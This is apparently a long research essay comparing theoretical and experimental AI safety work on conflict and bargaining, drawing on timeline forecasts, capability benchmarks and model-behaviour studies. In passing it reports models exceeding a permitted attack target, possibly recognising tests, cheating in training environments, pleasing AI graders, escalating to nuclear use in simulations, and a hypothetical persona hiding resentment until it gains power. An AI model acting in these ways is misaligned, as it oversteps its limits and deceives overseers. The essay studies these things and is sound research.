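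Experiments may be most useful for correcting theory. Suppose a researcher is sure that transformative AI will come late and thinks theory's *a* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1. Theory is then worth 0.28 or 0.07, an average of 0.175, so it looks better than experiments at 0.135. If an experiment could reveal which *a* is right, the researcher would do theory at 0.4 and switch to experiments at 0.1, for an average of 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.2075. That is 19% more than doing theory without checking. It would be worth spending a modest part of a theory budget on such an experiment, even if none of its measurements applied to any later system.

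No real experiment would be that informative, especially about an AI that isn't a language model. But even a partial answer could help theorists decide which assumption to examine next, such as the answer to whether models react to crude signals about a counterpart, the test suggested earlier. In Ord's terms, this is course setting, so it is most valuable early, when there are many years of theory left to redirect.

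Clifton's proposed experiments on people barely depend on the paradigm. If their *a* were 0.4, the same as theory's, they would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the late worlds, compared with 0.28 for theory.

### Diminishing returns

The calculations so far assume that each year of work on a method is worth as much as the last. If that were true, everyone should work on whichever method has the higher expected value, however uncertain they are about the future. At a 50% chance of "soon", experiments are worth 0.252 and theory 0.18. Splitting the effort equally would give 0.216, which is less than doing experiments alone. Uncertainty about which world will arrive therefore doesn't justify a mixture, unless people are willing to accept a lower expected value in exchange for less risk.

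The justification is that the first few people on a problem usually accomplish more than the next few. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a simple version of this. If people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 years of work to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of one extra year of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

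Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work on AI arriving within 20 years with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center in Oxford, were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. An extra year of work on the early scenario was therefore worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as one on the later scenario.

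A second version assumed that work done now makes the whole field grow, so adding 1% to the work so far also adds 1% to all later totals. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The researchers' median estimate was that the problem of later AI had received three times as much work as that of early AI. This made an extra year on the early scenario worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as a year on the later one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions.

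These estimates are more than a decade old and were uncertain even then. Guesses about the ratio of total future work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone could move the 3.3 to anywhere between about 0.5 and 10. The reasoning is more durable than the numbers, and it supports extra attention to short timelines for people doing direct research and less for people who mainly work to grow the field.

Under the 1/*x* rule, the best division of effort between the methods is also proportional to their values in the four-world calculation, because an extra year of effort is then worth the same in both.

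| Chance of "soon" | Value of experiments | Value of theory | Best split (experiments : theory) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.135 | 0.28 | 33 : 67 |
| 20% | 0.182 | 0.24 | 43 : 57 |
| 50% | 0.252 | 0.18 | 58 : 42 |
| 80% | 0.321 | 0.12 | 73 : 27 |
| 100% | 0.368 | 0.08 | 82 : 18 |

People who disagree a lot about timelines would now disagree fairly little about what a field should do. Someone who puts the chance of "soon" at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% would both want a substantial amount of each method. Even if its *a* were cut to 0.1, theory would get about 15% of the effort at a 50% chance of "soon".

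The split applies to everyone's work together, so one person's best choice depends on what others are already doing. If the whole field had the same six-to-one ratio of experimenters to theorists as the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 summer fellows, an extra year would be worth 0.252 ÷ 6 = 0.042 in experiments and 0.18 in theory at a 50% chance of "soon". Theory would be worth more even if "soon" were certain, at 0.08 compared with 0.061 for experiments. With theory's *a* at 0.1, however, the two would be worth nearly the same at 50%, and experiments would be worth much more if "soon" were certain.

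This comparison may overstate the value of theory. Under the 1/*x* rule, the first year of work on any problem is the most productive, but a theorist may need several years to learn the subject and finish a proof, and half a proof may be worth nothing. Below some minimum amount of effort, returns can therefore increase, and a very small group may do better to concentrate on one method. Persona research also differs from experiments on negotiation, which could be nearly as neglected as the theory.

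The field can mix methods even if each researcher uses only one. In Wiblin's summary, Ord recommends that the community have somebody working on each plausible timeline, while individuals specialize in what they are well placed to do. Personal fit can easily matter more than the differences in the table. At a 50% chance of "soon", experiments are worth 1.4 times as much as theory, so someone who is twice as productive at theory should do theory even without diminishing returns.

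## How much research time is left?

In the four-world calculation, experiments became the better choice once the chance of "soon" passed about 33.5%. In a November 2026 conversation, two forecasters gave estimates on either side of that threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%. By an intelligence explosion, they meant a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research until it produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that neither thought the gap between them was huge, but it could be enough to change which research method is the better choice.

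### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted that conversation, had just moved to a shorter timeline. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) most of a decade away or more. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. An important reason was that AI went from barely solving high school competition math problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

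Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, produced another forecast by running the AI Futures Project's model with settings that Kokotajlo chose in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of a forecast by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | August 2026 | Superintelligence | Median mid-2030, 46% before 2030 |
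| Patel | November 2026 | AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
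| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Each of these events differs from transformative AI. An intelligence explosion would almost certainly bring transformative AI, but transformative AI could also arrive without one, so Erdil's probability of transformative AI "soon" should be somewhat above 20%. Full automation requires much more than transformative AI does. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did while people still had plenty of work, so a 2040 median for full automation is compatible with transformative AI in the early 2030s.

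The people in the table are also not a representative panel, since Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil were all guests on Patel's podcast that month. The shift by several of them toward shorter timelines seems more informative. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, superintelligence had a 46% chance of arriving before 2030. Three months later, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the first topic was why AGI would take another three decades. Erdil now expects full automation in about 13 years.

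### The measurements behind short forecasts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

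There is no good current estimate of the best models' time horizon. It is probably longer than 16 hours on well-specified software tasks, but the measurement has become fragile. METR (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

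Patel reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost automated it by the end of that year. Two data points six months apart can't support much extrapolation, but Todd notes that other methods give similar dates.

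For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

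### Choosing experiments

Faster programming speeds up research less if AIs can't tell which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure that skill separately from programming. They gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. The models described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming each time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison.

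The main score is efficiency. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach some result and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

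In the same data, the models' scores relative to the experts rose more slowly when measured only by the quality of the final solution, ignoring computing time. On that measure they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. That is a gain of about 1.8 times a year, compared with 16 times for a three-month doubling time. The short and longer forecasts differ in large part over which rate better describes progress in AI research.

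The problems were also unusually tidy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models in four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. They didn't test whether models can pick a problem worth solving. They found no genuinely new component in 540 of the models' submissions, but the human experts' submissions had none either, so I would make less of this than some skeptics might.

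### Reasons to expect a longer wait

For AI research to take off without more chips or data, each improvement in AI has to make the next one easier to find, and this feedback loop has to continue through many large improvements. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is still too weak to give it a high probability.

A model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Jaffe and Sherburn cite, gives some numerical support for this doubt. In the model, progress sustains itself only if effective research effort grows by roughly 15% for each point that AI gains on an index of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better choice of experiments could make up the difference, but mainly in a fully automated lab. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under more favorable assumptions, and not at all if experiments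 take up more than about 30% of spending. A few jobs that only people can do could therefore slow the rest of the research.

Such jobs still seem to exist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that the forecast didn't match what they saw. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that models' weak ability to learn limits their usefulness, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work.

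Patel quotes Toby Ord on a different worry, that AI can now prove theorems but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do this, and that AI companies mostly need better training recipes, not new concepts. That is a decent reply about AI research, but it works less well for conflict theory, where much of the work has been finding the right concept.

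### From first idea to use

Oesterheld proposed the first version of safe Pareto improvements in 2016 and published the formal paper with Conitzer in 2022. The first tests of whether language models reason badly about these improvements came in 2026, ten years after the proposal. The pitch to AI companies is still in preparation.

Research on emergent misalignment moved much faster. Betley and colleagues released their first paper in February 2025, and Tan and colleagues described inoculation prompting that October. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting also worked on models that had learned to cheat in some of the company's real coding training environments. The research went from a first paper to a test inside a leading AI company in nine months. That isn't the same as routine use in a product, but it is further than safe Pareto improvements have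 got in ten years.

Follow-up work has also been quick. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2026 paper on inoculation adapters, small add-ons to a model. Researchers train one on the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns its task, and then remove it. They tried this in nine setups and found fewer surprising backdoors than with inoculation prompting, although suppressing the trait more strongly tended to reduce the wanted behavior too.

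The comparison is somewhat unfair to theory. Emergent misalignment is the field's biggest success, and an average experiment does worse. Taylor's measurement agenda dates from 2024, and the group behind it has since replaced it. Very few people worked on safe Pareto improvements, and for much of those ten years there were no language models capable enough to test. A theory project that starts now has definitions, proofs and a list of open problems to build on. Ten years is therefore probably too pessimistic, but the record contains no evidence that a new theoretical idea could reach AI companies in nine months.

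### The deadline may come earlier

Research can arrive before transformative AI and still be too late to change how a model behaves, because the findings have to reach the developer before the relevant training. Outsiders tend to see models after most of that training is over. METR made its observations about an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 by September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them. Companies also have internal models that are stronger than their public ones, so people who experiment on public models aren't studying the most capable systems.

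A second possible deadline is the automation of AI research. Once AIs choose most of the training methods, people may find it harder to change those methods, or even to notice which ones matter. If Kokotajlo is right, that could happen in 2027. It may not be a hard cutoff, since an AI doing research could read a paper on bargaining and apply it faster than a human team would. But the paper would have to exist already, and whoever sets the AI's goals would have to want it applied.

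A third possible deadline is the first binding commitment that causes lock-out, which the forecasts above don't date. Its timing depends on when people start giving agents the authority to bind others, which could happen with systems much like today's.

These earlier deadlines matter most if the remaining time is short. The AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence is about three and a half years after December 2026, or two years after it with TasteVal's rate. Subtracting one year for training and adoption leaves two and a half years in the first case and one in the second. With Erdil's median of 2040, subtracting a year makes little difference.

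### A project that starts now

A three-year theory project would end around the start of 2030. It has a 54% chance of finishing before superintelligence on the August settings of the AI Futures Model, and a 31% chance with TasteVal's rate. If it has to finish a year before superintelligence, the 54% also drops below half. These odds are much worse than Ord's estimate that a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. A researcher who agrees with Ord or Erdil can reasonably start such a project, but one who agrees with Kokotajlo should want something usable within the first year.

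That favors breaking theory into pieces. Some open questions about safe Pareto improvements are precise enough to hand to a model now, such as whether the proposed fix to the published renegotiation algorithm works, or whether the argument needs simultaneous commitments. AI is very good at proofs, so this part of the lead time may already have shrunk a lot. AI seems weaker at choosing what to prove. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a human benchmark of 77%. The proposals were for experiments, so this is only indirect evidence about theory, but it suggests that theorists should spend their time on definitions and assumptions and leave more of the proofs to AI.

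An experiment that takes a few months has a good chance of finishing in time under most, but not all, of these forecasts. On Christiano's estimate, even a one-year project has about a 1 in 3 chance of being overtaken if nobody slows down. AI can also shorten the work. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people speeding up a fine-tuning script with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

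Faster research probably won't shorten the time a company takes to act on the result. If an experiment takes six months and persuading a developer takes another six, making the research 1.8 times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to a little over nine. An experimenter with a short timeline may therefore gain more from talking to a safety team before designing the experiment, and finding out when its next training run begins, than from running the experiment faster. Automating the test from the start would also help, because the team could then repeat it on each new model without waiting for another paper.

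## Will transformative AI descend from language-model agents?

The four-world calculation treated descent from language-model agents as a yes-or-no question, with experiments five times as valuable if the answer was yes. But a future system could keep some features of today's agents and lose others. An AI with a new kind of network but the same training might behave much like current models, while one with a familiar network might behave very differently if its goals came from a new source.

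### What could change

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer architecture. If a company replaced it but kept the same text and training methods, most findings about spite or punitiveness would have a good chance of still holding, because on the persona account models pick up these traits from the text. Researchers can already test smaller departures from the usual design. Inception's Mercury models draft many words at once and then refine them, instead of writing one word at a time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Mercury 3 Preview at 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so these models are capable enough to be worth testing. If training one on insecure code also made it broadly misaligned, the effect probably wouldn't depend on writing one word at a time.

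Losing pretraining on human text would undermine current findings much more. AIs can become very good at some things without it, as networks that started from random weights did when they learned superhuman chess and Go purely by playing. But nothing in that training links insecure code to malice, so we would have little reason to expect emergent misalignment in such a system, and inoculation prompting would have no such link to counteract. Findings about how agents learn from each other's moves would hold up better, because two game-playing agents can get stuck in endless retaliation without any training on human text.

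Developers are already using more reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes substantial growth during 2025 in post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes a model's behavior. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of reinforcement learning only partly matched those of supervised fine-tuning, so a result from a model that imitated example answers may not hold for one that learned from rewards. Rewards can also teach conflict directly. If developers reward a negotiating agent for the money it wins, and threats work, it may learn to make threats regardless of the character it started with. Experimenters can study this too by training small negotiating agents in the same way.

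An agent that keeps learning after its release is harder to study, because a test before release measures only how it behaves at the start. Today's agents mostly learn during use by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar games and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, without training on the games themselves. An experimenter can copy such files, delete them or swap them between agents. If the network itself kept changing, two copies of one model could become quite different negotiators after a year with different counterparts. A measurement of how often the original model makes threats would soon be out of date, but a finding about how it changes after someone cheats it might still be useful.

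The source of an agent's goals probably matters most. Language-model agents get their goals from imitation, later training and the instructions they are given. If a future AI instead planned its actions to maximize a built-in reward, measurements of today's models would reveal little about its goals. It would also be closer to an idealized bargainer, so theory would become more useful and experiments less useful.

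### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The best evidence for continuity is that language models keep passing tests that were thought to require a new approach. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well AI handles problems it hasn't seen before. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalization and that the field needed a new framework. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that no system scored above 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

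ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of colored squares and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) said this would require new capabilities in exploration, planning, memory and working out goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, humans could solve every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with a person playing for the first time.

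The test has two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the developer designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
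| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The March and July scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard scores rose from almost zero to about 80% in eight months, so the case for continuity doesn't depend on the adapted setup. With that setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

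The gap between the columns matters for experiments on conflict. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, so some of its apparent lack of ability in July came from the software around the model. Similarly, an experimenter who finds that agents break commitments after ten rounds may be measuring what the software lets them remember, and should repeat the test with better memory before attributing the result to the model.

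What we can infer about continuity from these scores depends on how the models work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which sounds like the same lineage, but Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how the model works. Frieder's agent provides clearer evidence because it runs on an open-source language model. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using a single high-end chip. The leaderboard uses different games from those behind the table, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a language model with good notes can evidently score highly without any secret new method.

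ARC-AGI-3 is still a narrow test. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas bargaining between powerful AIs would have no fixed rules or definite end. ARC Prize doesn't consider passing the test proof of AGI. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of language models, also argues in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that inferring general intelligence from impressive results on particular tasks is a fallacy of composition.

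### Reasons to expect a different paradigm

In a survey of AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before models had made any real progress on ARC-AGI-2, and some would probably answer differently now. The question was also only about scaling, and a system could go beyond scaling, for example through heavier reinforcement learning and a better memory, and still be a direct descendant of today's agents.

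In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has fully worked out, and that it is much more powerful than the methods behind language models. Byrnes's main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without any textbooks, whereas language models start with text about all of it. Byrnes doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence, but thinks that once the brain-like algorithm produces anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

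Such an AI would also get its goals differently. Byrnes argues that much of language models' decent behavior comes from imitating people, while a brain-like AI would learn its goals from a reward function, a rule that scores how well things are going. Humans have innate drives that make most of them care about others. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be ruthless unless developers work out how to build in something similar. If that is right, researchers who find that a language model is cooperative or vengeful would learn almost nothing about the AIs that matter most.

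In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, former Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that current AI lacks ideas that general intelligence needs, without predicting a particular replacement. Benson-Tilsen also argues that AI's achievements can mislead us about this lack. When a person solves a hard problem, we can usually infer that they could also invent some of the concepts it requires, but an AI might solve the same problem using concepts that people had already written down. Benson-Tilsen has also warned against assuming that there is no obstacle to AGI just because nobody can name one.

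Results from the past year count against this argument. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it seems unlikely that people had already written down everything the proofs needed. But people did choose and state the problems, so AI may still lack the ability to ask good questions or create new fields, as Ord suggests. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. That would be a fairer test of Benson-Tilsen's view than ARC-AGI-3, whose games have rules that people already invented.

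Some researchers are building alternatives to language-model agents. Chollet's company, Ndea, is working on AI that writes its own programs to solve new problems. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares such systems to human programmers. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and instead searches for short programs that explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 per puzzle. People can read its reasoning directly, so agents built this way could verify each other's commitments much more easily than language models can. But AlexNot is far behind the best language models, and Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. When they combined AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural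 network, the score rose to 31.53%.

Language models may absorb such ideas. GPT-6 Astra described the ARC-AGI-3 games in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". Transformative AI could therefore need an extra ingredient, as critics argue, and still descend from language models.

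Transformative AI also doesn't have to be superintelligent. If Byrnes is right about superintelligence, language-model agents could still transform the world before anyone finds the brain-like algorithm. Experiments would then help with the first generation of dangerous agents, but perhaps not with the next. They would still be very useful if the first generation makes commitments that the next one inherits.

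### The same lineage with different behavior

Even if transformative AI descends from language-model agents, its behavior could differ enough from theirs to make old findings useless. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about eight weeks later, never did. A model could also score zero because it recognizes the test, so the real change may be smaller. Either way, a measurement made in July would have been a poor guide to the September result.

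Later versions don't always behave better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found the November version very intelligent but bad at working out what users wanted and too ready to do whatever an AI grader would rate highly.

The persona selection model gives a reason to expect more stability than this. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the personas a language model learned during pretraining. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Writing insecure code when nobody asked for it suggests malice, so training on it makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asked for insecure code, the same answer suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. This explains both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting.

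Research on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found one pattern of internal activity that controlled the misalignment more than any other. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the narrow training that caused the misalignment seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned. Later models trained on similar text should learn similar characters. Their training data will also include text about today's AI assistants, so they could pick up some of those assistants' character even if the architecture changes.

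Marks and colleagues think the persona selection model could plausibly stay as useful as it is now or become much less useful. They found no sign during 2025 that it was getting worse at predicting behavior. They expect that a massive increase in post-training would give AIs more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any persona, because reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior from scratch, as it did in chess and Go. But adapting an existing character may remain the easiest way for a network to satisfy its training.

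They also describe a halfway case that would complicate conflict research. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that tries different personas until one works, even though none of those personas cares about engagement. A model rewarded for winning concessions could do the same in negotiations, using a friendly persona with tough counterparts and a threatening one with timid counterparts. A researcher who tested each persona separately might find nothing unusually spiteful. The researcher would need to test the whole agent against many counterparts and see whether it makes threats when they are rewarded.

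*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true but argues that personas will fail anyway once AI becomes superintelligent. The training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so reinforcement learning would have to extend the Assistant's character to situations and concepts no human character has dealt with. People's values also develop as they learn, but through experience and reflection, whereas the AI would mostly be solving huge numbers of programming and math problems. The essay concludes that the two processes would probably produce different values.

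One commenter replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either, so the objection applies to almost any route to superintelligence. Another expected traits strengthened by training to persist, because nothing would change abruptly when the model crossed some threshold. That commenter worried more about a persona that resents its work and hides its resentment until it has enough power to act on it.

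The two worries affect experiments differently. If values drift only as AI approaches superintelligence, findings on current models could still hold for the agents that make the first dangerous commitments, since those agents may be much weaker than a superintelligence. If a model hides resentment, tests on weak models could be falsely reassuring from the start. Researchers would then learn more by looking for the resentment inside the network than by watching more negotiations.

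### How descent depends on timing

The calculation assumed a 90% chance of descent if transformative AI comes soon and 50% if it comes late. The first figure is higher because new paradigms usually take time to develop. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public five years later. A company that expects to reach transformative AI in two years has little reason to start again with an unproven method.

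AI systems that do AI research could shorten this process. Suppose that in a quarter of the "soon" worlds, AIs take over most AI research before transformative AI arrives, and that they replace language models often enough to cut the chance of descent in those worlds to 50%. The chance of descent across all "soon" worlds then falls from 90% to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. Experiments become the better choice when the chance of "soon" exceeds about 36%, rather than 33.5%, so this possibility has little effect on the choice of method.

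The scenario also requires language models that are good enough to invent their replacement but not good enough to transform the world first. If Benson-Tilsen is right that language models can't come up with the missing ideas, AI researchers built from language models won't find them quickly. Models that can find the ideas may already be close to transformative. The required range of ability is fairly narrow, but models could fall within it, because AI research may be easier to automate than most other work.

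Even then, experiments on language models would still be somewhat useful. The AIs that invented the new paradigm would probably also choose much of the training for the first systems built with it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that current models let their own values influence their answers. If the AIs choosing the training did the same, they might pass on some of their attitudes to threats and compromise.

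Byrnes's view also breaks the link between timelines and continuity. If a small team could go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence with a few dozen person-years of work, a new paradigm could arrive soon, with very little warning and without help from language models. Researchers would not have time to run a careful series of experiments on the new systems, and could use only what people had already worked out for agents in general. Someone who shares this view therefore has reason to do theory now, whatever their timeline.

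Even if transformative AI arrives late, it could still descend from language-model agents. Governments or companies might slow AI down, and developers could spend the extra years making these agents safer and cheaper. A researcher who expects a long wait because of regulation should therefore consider descent more likely than one who expects it because language models will stall. With a 90% chance of descent if transformative AI arrives late, experiments became the better choice at a 20% chance of "soon", so the two researchers could reasonably choose different methods even with identical timelines.

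New evidence will often change beliefs about timelines and paradigm continuity together. If language models do well on ARC-AGI-4 within a few months of its launch, researchers should expect transformative AI sooner and be more confident that it will descend from language models. If the models make little progress on it for years, both beliefs should move the other way, and the case for theory would get stronger.

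## Do findings on today's models hold for their successors?

Whether findings on one language model hold for the next is the easiest part of the dispute to test. Nobody can experiment on transformative AI yet, but companies replace their models every few months, and researchers can give an old model and its successor the same task. If conflict behavior changes sharply between successive models, a shared paradigm isn't enough to make findings carry over.

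In several recent experiments, small changes in the experiment affected the results as much as switching model generations did, so those comparisons between generations mean little.

### How much the setup matters

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 two-player simulations of nuclear crises, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the players. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

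GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried it only in games without a deadline would have thought it very restrained. Claude's win rate moved the other way, from six of six games without a deadline to two of six with one.

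The deadlines came with their own storylines, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. The simulation also sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one to imitate accidents, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes alerts and posturing. Actual use of battlefield nuclear weapons ranged from 64% of games for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude.

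Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got much lower rates when they asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in only 8% to 23% of their answers. Some of the gap could come from the format, because a model that picks a nuclear option 8% of the time would pick one at least once in 81% of 20-turn games if its choices were independent.

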